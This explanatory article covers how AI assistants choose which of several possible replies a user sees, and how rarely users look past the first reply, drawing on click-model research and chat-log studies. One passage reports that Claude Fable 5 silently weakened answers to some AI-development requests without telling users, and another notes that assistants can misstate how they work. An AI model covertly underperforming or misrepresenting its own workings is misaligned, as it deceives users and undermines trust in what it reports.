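# How much it matters which AI answer is shown when users rarely look past the first

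## What does it mean to select an AI's output?

An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The process is partly random, so the same request sent twice can produce two different replies. The user normally sees only one of the possible replies, and in most cases the model never generates the others.

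A candidate response is any one of the different replies that a model could give to a request. Output selection is any process, including chance, that decides which candidate the user sees. Search engines make a similar choice more openly, by showing a ranked list of results, so a user who dislikes the first can try the second. Most assistants instead have a single-answer display, which shows only one candidate. How much that one response matters depends as much on how often users stop at the answer they get as on how much the candidates differ.

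### One request, several candidates

Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether she should use $10,000 of savings, which earn 2% a year, to pay off a $10,000 loan at 6%, and the assistant generates three candidate answers. In the first, it says yes, because the loan costs her $600 a year and the savings earn $200, and adds that she should keep a little cash for emergencies. In the second, it gives the same figures but opens with the danger of losing her job with nothing in the bank, and suggests paying off half. In the third, it congratulates her on saving and advises her to leave the money alone because compound interest will outgrow the loan.

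The third is wrong, because 2% does not outgrow 6%, with or without compounding. It is also the friendliest of the three. The first two agree on every fact and differ only in framing, yet she might well do different things after reading them. If she follows whatever she reads, the difference between seeing the first candidate and seeing the third is worth up to $400 to her in the first year. The stake of a selection is this difference in the user's outcome between seeing one candidate and seeing another. For a question about the capital of France, the stake is close to zero, because practically every candidate gives the same answer.

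### Sampling and temperature

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities (this is called sampling) and adds it to the text. The model computes the next probabilities from the text so far, so an early draw can change the whole answer. Suppose the reply to the loan question has a 60% chance of opening with "Yes", a 30% chance of opening with "It" (as in "It depends") and a 10% chance of opening with "Keep". If the software draws "Keep", the rest of the reply will tend to argue for keeping the savings.

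Temperature is a setting that controls how much room chance gets. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the three openings above move to about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at T = 2 they flatten to about 47%, 33% and 19%. As T approaches zero, the chance of selecting the most probable token approaches 100%. A low temperature makes replies more predictable, but not necessarily more correct. If "Keep" had been the most probable opening, a low temperature would have produced the bad advice almost every time.

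Many current models write out reasoning before they reply. Sampling applies to the reasoning too, so two runs can diverge before the first visible word.

### How one candidate reaches the screen

In the simplest method, a single draw, the model generates one reply and the user gets it. This is still a selection, even though nobody compares replies, because chance determines which of the model's possible replies the user reads.

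In best-of-N, the model generates N candidates, say sixteen, and a second model, the reward model, scores each of them. The user sees the one with the highest score. Developers train reward models on human judgements, typically records of which of two replies people preferred, so the score predicts how good people will find a reply. Accuracy raises the score only as far as people notice and reward it. A reward model that overrates warmth could give the highest score to the congratulatory but mistaken loan advice. How strongly best-of-N shifts replies in practice has to be measured, but generating N replies takes N times the computing of generating one, and the user has to wait until all N are finished.

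For questions with a short final answer, a provider can run the model several times in parallel and show a reply that reaches the most common conclusion. This kind of majority vote, known as self-consistency, makes the model's most likely answer even more likely to be shown, whether or not it is right. If each attempt at a yes-or-no question is right 60% of the time, the majority of five attempts is right about 68% of the time. But if each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time.

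Filters remove candidates without ranking them. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, checks the request or the draft and blocks it if it falls into a forbidden category. The system must then show something else, such as a refusal or a reply from another model. Routing happens before any candidate exists, when software decides which of several models will answer. Each model has its own set of possible answers, so the router picks the set and some other process, often chance, picks an answer from it.

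### What the large assistants disclose

The companies' help pages from the second half of 2026 describe routing and filtering at some length but contain much less about whether their systems rank several drafts.

Paying ChatGPT users now make much of the choice themselves. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, subscribers pick a model and a thinking level, while people on the Free and Go plans get a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna. ChatGPT also makes some switches automatically. It may continue with another model when someone uses up a thinking allowance, and it moves subscribers on the $200 Pro plan who reach their weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 Thinking at the Medium level. A setting for business customers controls whether ChatGPT adds thinking by itself while the fast "Instant" level is on. Real-time checks can also lead to refusals of riskier biology and cybersecurity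 requests.

Automatic routing used to play a larger part in ChatGPT. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system might move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model, one message at a time (quoted in Willison, 2025). By GPT-5.4, the news site The Decoder reported, users had to turn on automatic switching from Instant to Thinking in settings. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's help page said that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety". The late November version lacks that line, so it is unclear whether OpenAI ended the practice or only removed the sentence.

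Neither version states whether ChatGPT ever drafts several candidates and picks one. OpenAI writes that with GPT-6 a response may begin while ChatGPT is still thinking, and a reply that starts to appear before it is complete cannot have been chosen from a set of finished replies. But OpenAI could still have ranked openings or hidden reasoning, so this is only weak evidence against selection.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives the fullest account of filtering. It describes classifiers that check every request to Claude Fable, the company's strongest generally available line, along with everything else the model reads, including memory, files and web results. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. After most blocks, the system runs the request again on a model from the less capable Opus line, shows a notice and labels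 the reply with that model's name. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Requests that try to extract the model's reasoning get no substitute reply, and a block can also cut off an answer partway through. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead.

Opus has a similar system one level down. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* adds that the company's work on these safeguards includes "factoring in a range of account trust signals", so two people who send identical words might get replies from different models. Most users will rarely encounter these switches. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. Neither help page mentions how many candidates Claude generates for an ordinary request.

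At first, the notice and the label did not cover every category. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the model's 319-page system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, disclosed that Fable would quietly weaken its answers to some requests about cutting-edge AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that a user could receive the weaker answer without knowing it, and researchers objected within hours. In a later revision of the card, Anthropic replaced the hidden measure with a fallback to an Opus model. When users see only one answer, a deliberately weakened reply looks just like an ordinary mediocre one, and users learned of this practice from the system card rather than from the answers themselves.

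Of the three assistants, only Gemini has help pages that mention alternative drafts. In August 2026, before the release of Gemini 4, Google's *Use Gemini Apps* told users that for some prompts they could open "other drafts that Gemini creates", though only for the latest response. According to an older Gizmodo article, every prompt produced several drafts when it was published, and the app showed one immediately. Google's help page does not explain why one draft is shown first. Google also offers a slower mode, Deep Think. The Decoder describes it as generating, evaluating and combining several ideas in parallel, and likens it to self-consistency. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, also describes it as exploring several hypotheses at once. Combining goes beyond selecting, since the final reply need not match any single attempt.

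Companies publish more than help pages, and a company may use a method that its help pages don't mention. Asking the assistant is a poor way to find out, because its account of how it chose a reply is itself a sampled reply. Turley promised that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but Google warns in *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* that Gemini can misrepresent how it works.

### Training makes the set, selection picks from it

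In training, a company adjusts the model's internal numbers to make some replies more likely and others less likely. Suppose one reply in ten to the loan question contains the compound-interest mistake. Further training might cut that to one in a thousand in every product that uses the model. A selection step could instead leave the model unchanged and discard the mistaken reply whenever it appears. The two remedies may look the same to the user, but selection can only choose from the replies the model writes. If all sixteen candidates get the interest wrong, the selected reply will be wrong too.

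Training and selection overlap somewhat. Companies also use reward models in training, where a high score makes similar replies more probable from then on. The set of candidates depends on more than training, because the model receives the provider's standing instructions, the user's stored memory and any search results along with the question, and each of them shifts the probabilities. Someone who has seen a single reply cannot tell which of these produced it, or even whether it is typical of the model or the kind of reply it gives one time in fifty.

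### One answer beside a ranked list

A page of search results shows several alternatives, each with a title, a source and usually a line or two of text. Their order still matters a great deal. Researchers often describe its effect with a cascade model, in which users read from the top and stop at the first result that seems good enough. But the second result is already on the screen when users decide whether to read it. When only one answer is displayed, the user may have no sign that a second candidate exists or that it conflicts with the one shown.

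Looking at another AI answer also takes more effort than looking at another search result, which takes only a glance or a click. Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps* explains that signed-in users can press a button to get a new version of the most recent response, and use arrows to move between versions. Regenerating means asking again without adding any information. The user has to wait for the new version, and it may count against an allowance, since Google has announced usage limits that depend on how much computing is used and refresh every five hours up to a weekly cap. The user then has to read the new version, which may be several paragraphs long and mostly like the old one, with nothing marking where they differ.

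Then there is the matter of who wrote the alternatives. Search results usually come from different authors, with different sources and different things to sell. Candidate responses to one request come from the same model, or at most from a few models of one company. If nine in ten candidates share a mistake, a second look will most likely bring the mistake back, and the user may take the repetition for confirmation. (Web pages copy from each other as well, so the contrast is one of degree.)

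Real products don't divide neatly into ranked lists and single answers. Many assistants put links under their replies, and search engines now place AI summaries above their results. A reply that recommends five restaurants is still one candidate, even though it may look like a ranked list, and another generated reply might have named a different five. The technology also doesn't limit products to showing one answer. When Gemini was still called Bard, Google occasionally showed two drafts side by side and asked which one the user preferred, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Bard With Side By Side Drafts*.

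### Not looking further, and accepting

Deference to the first answer means accepting the first response without seeking or comparing another. Accepting an answer and looking no further don't always happen together. The woman with the loan might read only one reply but ignore it because she finds it too cheerful. Or she might regenerate three times, compare the versions, and still accept the wrong one because it is the most pleasant to read.

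A bad first reply does its full damage only when a user doesn't look at another response and accepts the first. Suppose 90% of users never look at a second response, and half of those accept a bad first one. The bad reply then misleads 45% of all users. Halving either rate would halve the harm. A button that makes other drafts easier to reach affects the first rate, while a warning about errors mainly affects the second.

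Researchers need different evidence to study whether users seek another answer and whether they accept the one they see. Usage logs can show how often people regenerate a reply or send a refinement, a follow-up message that corrects or adds to the request, but not whether a user who stopped writing believed the reply, gave up on it, or checked it elsewhere. Experiments that give people a wrong answer can measure acceptance directly. If participants have no way to get another answer, however, the results don't show how often users would seek one.

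## How far do people look down a ranked list?

Search researchers had to distinguish the results people look at from the ones they choose long before AI assistants existed. A search engine's logs record which results people click, and on most pages the top result gets the most clicks. People may click it because it is the best result, since the search engine tries to put the best one first. Or they may click it because it is on top, and would have clicked almost anything there. Researchers call this second effect position bias, meaning that the same result gets more clicks high on the page than it would further down.

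Ordinary logs mix the two explanations, which can mislead even the people who run the search engine. *Measurement and Applications of Position Bias in a Marketplace Search Engine* (Demsyn-Jones, 2022) describes how this happened at Thumbtack, a website where people hire plumbers, dog walkers and other professionals. The company had estimated position bias from its early logs. When its engineers later reordered some results at random, they found much less of it. Part of the apparent effect of the top position came from the quality of the professionals who appeared there.

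### Swapping neighbours on a live search engine

In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (2008), Craswell, Taylor and colleagues measured position bias by swapping two neighbouring results on the first page for some users of a major search engine. For example, they swapped the first result with the second, or the ninth with the tenth. Because the same two results appeared in both orders, any systematic difference in clicks had to come from the order. They collected over 100,000 data sets, according to the thesis *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013).

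The researchers tested four hypotheses about how clicks depend on position:

- Position has no effect. People click on whatever has the most promising title and snippet (the line or two of text under the title).
- Some users click on the top result whatever it is, and everyone else judges by the text.
- Attention fades down the page, so each rank has its own fixed chance that a user looks at it. This is the examination model.
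- Users follow the cascade model: they click on the first result that looks worthwhile and read no further.

The examination and cascade models make different predictions about moving a result from second place to first. Under the examination model, the move multiplies the result's clicks by the same factor on every page. Under the cascade model, the gain depends on the result that used to be first. If that result was poor, most users were already reading past it, so the move increases clicks only a little. If it was excellent, few users reached second place, so the move increases clicks a lot.

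The cascade model predicted the clicks best, while the examination model did barely better than assuming no position bias. The cascade model predicted the effect of swapping the first two results extremely well and did well for the second and third, but it was unremarkable for the third and fourth. Further down the page, it did worse than assuming no position bias.

Craswell and colleagues attribute this to weak position bias at lower ranks, combined with noisy data, because few people click there. The thesis offers another explanation, which is that the cascade model allows for only one click. That fits someone searching for a particular website, who wants one result and usually finds it near the top, but someone researching a broad topic may open several pages.

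### What happens when two results change places

Let rᵢ be the attractiveness of the result at rank i, meaning the chance that a user who reads its title and snippet clicks on it. In the cascade model, a user reaches rank i only after passing over everything above it, so the chance of a click there is

P(click at i) = rᵢ × ∏ⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (1 − rⱼ)

where the product runs over all the higher ranks j. Suppose a page lists three results, A, B and C, with attractiveness 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Half of all users click on A. The other half read B, and 40% of them click, which makes 0.20. The remaining 30% of users read C, and 30% of them click, which makes 0.09. Now swap A and B:

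| Result | Attractiveness | Clicks in the order A, B, C | Clicks in the order B, A, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Any result | | 0.79 | 0.79 |

B gets twice as many clicks and A gets two fifths fewer, which matters a lot to whoever owns the two pages. But the chance that a user clicks on something stays at 0.79. Users leave without clicking only if they pass over all three results, and the probability of that is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, whatever order the results are in.

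The swap does less harm to users when they can tell good results from bad ones by their snippets. Suppose a good page with attractiveness g moves from first place to second, behind a bad page with attractiveness b. Its clicks fall from g to g(1 − b), a loss of g × b. If the snippet shows that the bad page is bad, b might be 0.05, and a good page with attractiveness 0.5 loses only 0.025. If the bad page looks just as good, b is also 0.5, the loss is 0.25, and half of the good page's visitors go to the bad page instead.

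The calculation also assumes, as the cascade model does, that users continue down the list until they click on something or reach the end. In the cascade model, users never return to the list after a click. Later models relaxed both assumptions.

### When a promising result disappoints

Users can't know what a page contains before opening it, so *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking* (Chapelle and Zhang, 2009) gives each result two probabilities. The attractiveness a is the chance that a user who reads the snippet clicks, and the satisfaction s is the chance that a user who has clicked finds what they wanted. A dynamic Bayesian network models a sequence of steps in which hidden facts at one step, such as whether the user was satisfied, affect the probabilities at the next.

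The user reads the first snippet and clicks with probability a. After a click, the user is satisfied with probability s and stops searching. Anyone who is still unsatisfied, whether or not they clicked, goes on to the next result with probability γ and gives up otherwise. The chance of a click at rank i is then

P(click at i) = aᵢ × ∏ⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ γ(1 − aⱼsⱼ)

The cascade model is the special case in which γ = 1 and every click satisfies.

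When a snippet misleads, the order of results matters much less if users can return to the list after a click. Suppose result A attracts half of those who read its snippet but satisfies 20% of those who click, while B attracts 40% and satisfies 90%. If nobody returns after a click, as in the cascade model, putting B first satisfies 42% of users and putting A first satisfies 28%. Under the newer model, with γ = 0.9, the figures are 42% and 39%, because most of the people whom A disappoints go back to the list and reach B.

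This recovery depends on users noticing that they have opened a bad page. In the model, users judge for themselves whether a page satisfies them, so a page with a confident wrong answer can do so. The researchers found a milder form of this problem when they compared their model's estimates with the judgements of professional editors. The two disagreed on 20% of pairs of results. For "travel insurance", users clicked more on famous insurers than on the small specialist companies that the editors considered more relevant.

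To test the model, Chapelle and Zhang used 58 million search sessions from the UK. They held back the sessions in which a given page came first, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted how often people would click on that page in first place. The predictions were best with γ at 0.9. At that value, about 39% of the users whom nothing satisfies would still reach the tenth result, so users in this model are fairly persistent. (Setting γ to 1 made the predictions only slightly worse.)

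One search shows how much the results above a page can affect its clicks. When www.myspace.com came first for the query "myspace", 97% of users clicked on it, but only 11% did when it came second. Moving from first to second place roughly halved a page's clicks on average, but the drop was larger here because the page in first place was uk.myspace.com, which was just what British users wanted. A model with a fixed effect for each position, fitted to the other sessions, predicted a click rate of 21% in first place, while the dynamic Bayesian network predicted 95%. The researchers argue that clicks fall off quickly in searches for a particular website because the top result is usually excellent, not because people read the list differently. If so, the type of search matters less than the thesis suggests.

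The evidence that separating attraction from satisfaction improves rankings is weaker. The dynamic Bayesian network scored 0.748 on a standard measure of how well a ranking matches editors' judgements, and the cascade model scored 0.730. But ranking by attractiveness alone scored 0.744, too close to 0.748 to rule out chance. That gap grew and became statistically significant only when the researchers also counted clicks on other parts of the page, such as advertisements and the "next" button.

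### Putting a number on a bad order

The table above suggests that swapping A and B costs users nothing, but some of them now have to read further to find what they want. Expected reciprocal rank, a measure of ranking quality that Chapelle and other researchers proposed in 2009, takes the extra effort into account. As *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* explains, it combines the cascade formula with a discount for depth:

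ERR = Σᵢ (1/i) × Rᵢ × ∏ⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (1 − Rⱼ)

Rᵢ is the chance that result i satisfies a user who reaches it, and everything after 1/i is the chance that the search ends at result i. A search that ends at the second result counts half as much as one that ends at the first, and one that ends at the third counts a third as much.

Human judges give each result a grade g, which the measure converts into a probability, R = (2^g − 1)/2^gmax, where gmax is the highest possible grade. On a scale from 0 to 4, a grade of 4 gives 15/16, or about 0.94, so even a perfect result leaves a small chance that the user reads on. A grade of 2 gives only 3/16, or about 0.19.

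If A, B and C satisfy users with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the original order scores 0.50 + 0.20/2 + 0.09/3 = 0.63. Swapping A and B lowers the score to 0.40 + 0.30/2 + 0.09/3 = 0.58, a drop of about 8%. The drop depends on the choice of discount, and the inventors admitted that "there is nothing particular about that choice". Halving the value of a search that ends at the second result seems harsh, since glancing at a second snippet takes only a moment.

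### Eye movements and trust in the ranking

Clicks don't show whether people read the results they didn't click. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) used eye tracking to record where Cornell University students looked while using Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is.

On average the students read from top to bottom, and results visible only by scrolling got much less attention. But they didn't always stop at the first good result, as they would in a strict cascade. Before clicking on the top result, they had already looked at the second 57% of the time, the third 30% of the time and the fifth 9% of the time. They seem to have quickly compared neighbouring results. Some researchers now model this behaviour. *Investigating the Robustness of Counterfactual Learning to Rank Models*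 (2024), for instance, includes simulated users who compare adjacent results before they click.

The students looked at the top two results almost equally often but clicked on the top one far more, so failing to look can't explain the gap in clicks. To test whether the quality of the results explained it, the researchers ran a second round in which software could change the order of Google's results. Some students saw the normal order, some saw the top two results swapped, and some saw the whole page in reverse. None of them suspected anything. Separate judges, who saw the results in a shuffled order, rated how promising each one looked.

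Both relevance and position affected the clicks of students who saw the swapped order. When the more relevant of the top two results was in first place, they clicked only the top result 15 times and only the second result once. When the more relevant one was in second place, they clicked only the top result 10 times and only the second result 7 times. The researchers call the effect of position "trust bias", meaning that people favour a high-ranked result because they trust the search engine's ranking, even when they have looked at a better result below it.

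The reversed pages are a harsher test of whether users can compensate for a bad order. Students who saw them read more snippets and clicked on lower results, at an average rank of 4.03 instead of 2.66. But they compensated only partly. They made 0.64 clicks per search instead of 0.80, where the cascade model would predict no change, and the results they chose near the top of the page were less relevant than those other students chose there.

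Only 16 students in the second round produced usable recordings. Of these, five saw swapped results and five saw reversed ones. The statistical test for trust bias also treats clicks as independent, although each student contributed several. The researchers don't report a test for the fall in clicks.

Other studies support this. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) found that students examined deliberately worsened results more carefully but were still less successful. It shares several authors with the previous paper, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank on web search* (Guan and Cutrell, 2007), from Microsoft, moved the result that people needed to different places on the page. When it was low down, people searched for longer and found it less often, especially when they were looking for information instead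 of a particular site. The title of a later eye-tracking study, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, suggests that the habit may have weakened since then.

### Larger tests, and where the cascade model fails

*A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018) tested how people click when an academic library's search system shows recommendations in random order. Higher places still got more clicks. But whichever place held the most relevant item got about 29% more clicks than usual, even when it was near the bottom. Some users evidently read the whole list and could pick out the best item.

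Demsyn-Jones calls the literal cascade model "easy to refute" with Thumbtack's data. Some visitors contact nobody but leave before seeing the whole list. Others contact several professionals, or scroll back up to someone they passed earlier. Among visitors who contacted exactly two people from one list, about 30% contacted the lower-ranked one first. People hiring a plumber have good reason to compare, so the cascade may describe them less accurately than people looking for a website. In Chapelle and Zhang's web searches, only about 3% of sessions contained clicks out of order.

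In other models, people can skip results. One from Yahoo, quoted in the blog post *Modeling how searchers look at search results* (2008), bases the chance that a user looks at a result on its rank and its distance from the last click. Users in this model tend to give up after a long run of unattractive snippets. The model predicted clicks much better than earlier ones, including the cascade model. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2014) found in a commercial search engine's logs that people don't always read results in sequence, especially sponsored ones.

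A model can also fit past clicks well and still give wrong results. In *Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation for Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, Vardasbi, de Rijke and Markov (2020) simulated users who followed a cascade. Correcting the clicks for position bias as if each rank had a fixed chance of attention left part of the bias in place. A cascade-based correction, in turn, did worse when the simulated users had fixed attention. Deffayet, Renders and de Rijke (2022) also used simulated users in *Evaluating the Robustness of Click Models to Policy Distributional Shift*, and found that models fitted to clicks on one ranking can predict clicks on another badly. There is even less reason to rely on them when the page itself changes, for example when an AI summary appears above the links.

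Random reordering avoids this problem because it directly measures the effect of a different order. Thumbtack did this on half of its traffic. In each of those searches, the software picked one of 11 pairs of positions, nearly all of them neighbours, and swapped the two professionals in them. Position bias was strong in the first few places and levelled off further down. Yet the share of visitors who contacted anyone fell by only 0.47%, which could be chance (p = 0.09).

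That figure understates the harm from a bad order at the top, because the top two professionals swapped places in only about one in eleven of these searches. But even if those swaps caused the entire drop, they reduced the share of visitors making contact by only about 5% in the searches where they happened. Most of the contacts seem to have moved from one professional to another instead of disappearing, as in the example with A and B. Neighbours in a well-ordered list are usually of similar quality, so swapping them makes the order only slightly worse. When Joachims and his colleagues reversed the order of the whole page, clicks fell by a fifth.

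## How often do people ask for a second answer?

The Cornell students in the eye-tracking study often glanced at Google's second result before clicking on the first. Users of an AI assistant usually have to ask for a second answer, and those requests appear in chat logs.

One large public collection of logs comes from WildChat, a website where researchers offered free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect the conversations anonymously. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a release with over a million conversations and had GPT-4o sort the users' messages into classes:

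| Kind of message | What the user does | Share of all messages | Share of follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | Opens the conversation | 27.07% | |
| New request | Changes the topic, or rewrites the request substantially | 40.40% | 55.4% |
| Refinement | Adds a clarification or feedback | 26.51% | 36.4% |
| Bare repeat | Sends the same request with nothing new | 4.77% | 6.5% |
| Praise | Expresses satisfaction | 1.25% | 1.7% |

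The last column leaves out first requests, because users can't ask for a second answer before getting the first. Bare repeats, the closest thing in these logs to regeneration, make up only about one in fifteen follow-ups. Refinements are more than five times as common.

The classification seems to cover only conversations with at least two user messages. If 27.07% of the classified messages open a conversation, these conversations average 3.7 user messages, compared with 2.54 for the whole dataset. Users made about one refinement per conversation and one bare repeat for every six conversations. They refined more as a conversation went on, and after the fifth turn, 83% of their messages were refinements.

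### Bare repeats and regeneration

Counting retyped requests is only a rough substitute for counting regenerations. A count of messages misses people who press a retry button, because they type nothing. Retyping a request also produces a slightly different kind of second answer, because the model processes its first answer along with the rest of the conversation, whereas a regeneration leaves that answer out. Seeing the first answer may make the new reply more similar to it or more different.

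Some people repeat a request without doubting the first answer. Someone who asks twice for a cat name, for example, probably just wants more names. But Jin and colleagues counted a substantially rewritten request as a new one, so the 40.40% must include some people who were trying again for the same thing.

The logs also come from older models. Even the largest WildChat release ends in July 2025, with models such as GPT-4.1-mini and o1. Jin and colleagues expected their percentages to change considerably as models improved. Better answers give people less reason to repeat themselves, but people may bring harder requests to better models, so it is unclear whether the rate has risen or fallen.

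### Many conversations end at the first reply

Most WildChat conversations ended after the first reply. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 4.4 million replies from the largest WildChat release and found that users sent another message after 17.6% of first replies, but after 73.5% of later ones.

The same researchers found a similar rate at compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put one question to two anonymous models and compare the answers. Visitors asked a second question in 23.1% of 324,029 conversations, and those who had already continued did so again 51.2% of the time. These visitors saw two answers from the start, so they had less need to ask for another. In a separate set of short prompts that many visitors had typed identically, only 8.8% asked a second question. These prompts, such as asking for the capital of France, give people little reason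 to continue.

The logs don't show why people stopped. Chen and colleagues point out that the reply may have answered their question. Some users may also have asked again in a new conversation, which the logs count separately.

Slow answers lead some people to stop. To separate the effect of a slow answer from that of a difficult question, Chen and colleagues compared days when a model's provider was busy, and all its answers came late, with days when it wasn't. At compar:IA, doubling the wait lowered the chance of a second question by roughly 1.3 percentage points. Most of the loss came from very long waits. WildChat users were also less likely to continue after slow replies. Regenerating an answer means waiting again, so slow models may discourage people from asking for a second one, though these effects are small compared with the number of people who stop anyway.

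### Regular users continue more

About 95% of WildChat's users had only one conversation. By contrast, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, recruited 300 people who had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations. Participants requested their histories from OpenAI under the EU's data-protection law and donated them. The resulting dataset has 825,000 turns, each made up of one prompt and one reply.

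The donated conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 in the largest WildChat release. Every conversation has exactly one last reply, so the share of replies that got any follow-up is

share with a follow-up = 1 − 1 / (average turns per conversation)

which gives about 83% for the donated logs and 40% for WildChat. Heavy use alone doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers drew 300 WildChat users who met the same activity requirements, their conversations averaged only 2.6 turns. People may simply do different things on a free research website from what they do in their own ChatGPT account. (The average for the donated logs also owes a lot to some very long conversations, and it doesn't show how many conversations ended at the first reply.)

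Follow-up rates also vary by product. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered conversations that users had shared through public links. Those from ChatGPT averaged 5.28 turns, and those from Perplexity, which answers questions with links to web sources, averaged 1.41. By the same formula, 81% of ChatGPT replies got a follow-up, compared with 29% of Perplexity replies. People choose which conversations to share, so neither figure is typical of everyday use. But the gap fits the idea that people who use an assistant like a search engine often leave after one answer.

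Users often continue a conversation by accepting ChatGPT's own suggestion, so a long conversation doesn't necessarily mean that they are questioning what they read. A reply about back pain might end with an offer to write an exercise plan, and a user who says yes has continued without looking past the first answer about their back. In donated conversations of more than one turn, participants took up a suggestion like this in 18.3% of turns and passed over one in another 24.6%. The share of conversations in which they took up at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period of the data. Karnam and colleagues used GPT-4o for these labels too, and it agreed with human judgement 75% of the time, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

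### How common is refinement?

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) seems to contradict the idea that people settle for the first response. It found refinement in 85.7% of 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January 2026. It defined refinement as building on earlier exchanges "rather than accepting the first response and moving to a new task".

But the sample contained only conversations with several exchanges, so it excluded everyone who read one answer and left. If half of all Claude conversations ended after one reply, about 43% of all conversations would include refinement, and if four fifths did, about 17% would. Anthropic doesn't say what proportion actually end after one reply.

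Counting by conversation also raises the figure, because a single refinement makes the whole conversation count. Suppose each follow-up has a 36% chance of being a refinement, as in WildChat, independently of the others. A conversation with four follow-ups would then contain at least one refinement about 83% of the time (1 − 0.64⁴). So Anthropic's 85.7% and WildChat's 36% could reflect much the same behaviour.

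People who refined their requests were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as people who didn't, and four times as likely to point out missing context. Anthropic notes that these are only correlations. A difficult task might cause both the extra requests and the extra questions.

The two habits came apart when Claude produced something finished, such as a document, an app or a piece of code. This happened in 12.3% of the conversations. Compared with the rest, these conversations were more likely to include refinement, by 9.7 percentage points, but users checked less:

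- They were 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context.
- They were 3.7 points less likely to check facts.
- They were 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning.

A polished result may look as if it needs no checking. Anthropic also suggests that accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing an interface, and that users may test the result somewhere the company can't see. Running a program and finding that it works is a fairly good check, even if the user never mentions it in the conversation, but asking for a different font in a report doesn't check whether its numbers are right.

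### Designs and code

Adobe Express, an online design tool, offers both a ranked list and an assistant to the same population of users. Someone who searches its gallery for a birthday invitation can scan 40 templates and click on one. In the chat, the assistant picks or makes a design and shows the user only that one. Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku (2027) compared the two in *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently*, using data from August 2026. Users made second tries more often in chat, where the reformulation rate was 44.4%, than in the gallery, where it was 33.1%.

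Liang and colleagues at Adobe argue that the two rates measure different behaviour. Gallery users reformulate because the results were irrelevant, while chat users mostly want to change the design in front of them, for example by making it bluer. The rate was also higher only in chat. Across the whole assistant, including the version inside the design editor, it was 31.2%, slightly below the gallery's. Abandonment in Adobe's logs was 59.5% in chat and 53.3% in the gallery, though the chat figure is too high because it includes some people who later exported their design.

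Factual mistakes are harder for users to spot than an invitation in the wrong colour. Liang and colleagues say their measurements miss confident wrong answers that nobody checks.

Programmers get plenty of feedback from the code itself, which may not run. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent (it changed the wrong file), rejecting its work (undo that) or reporting a failure (the tests still fail). The figure was 50.2% when it included times users interrupted the agent while it was working. Users pushed back at similar rates even in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code.

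These figures need some discounting. A small language model applied the labels, and in a check of 100 prompts, its labels for whether a prompt was pushback matched human ones 79% of the time. Users who changed their own minds were counted as correcting the agent. The programmers had also chosen to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool. The figures also err in the other direction, because the tool usually didn't save a session when the programmer threw away all the agent's work, so some of the worst failures are missing.

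The rates from different products also can't go into one ranking, because the studies classify similar requests differently. In the Adobe data, asking for a bluer design counts as a reformulation, while Baumann and colleagues give a request to turn a button blue as an example of a prompt that is *not* pushback. In both datasets, people ask for changes very often when their work is in front of them and they can see or test what is wrong with it.

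### Reworking an answer or seeing a rival

Users who ask for changes rarely get a different candidate answer. For example, the woman who asked about her loan got friendly but wrong advice to keep her savings. If she asks for a shorter version, the model will probably shorten the congratulations and keep the mistake about compound interest. She could ask for five refinements and still have the wrong advice.

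If she regenerates instead, and one reply in ten contains the mistake, the new reply has a 90% chance of avoiding it. She may then notice that the two answers disagree, even if she knew nothing about interest rates. A refinement can also correct the mistake, perhaps more reliably, but only if she has already found the problem herself and asks about the right thing, such as whether 6% is more than 2%.

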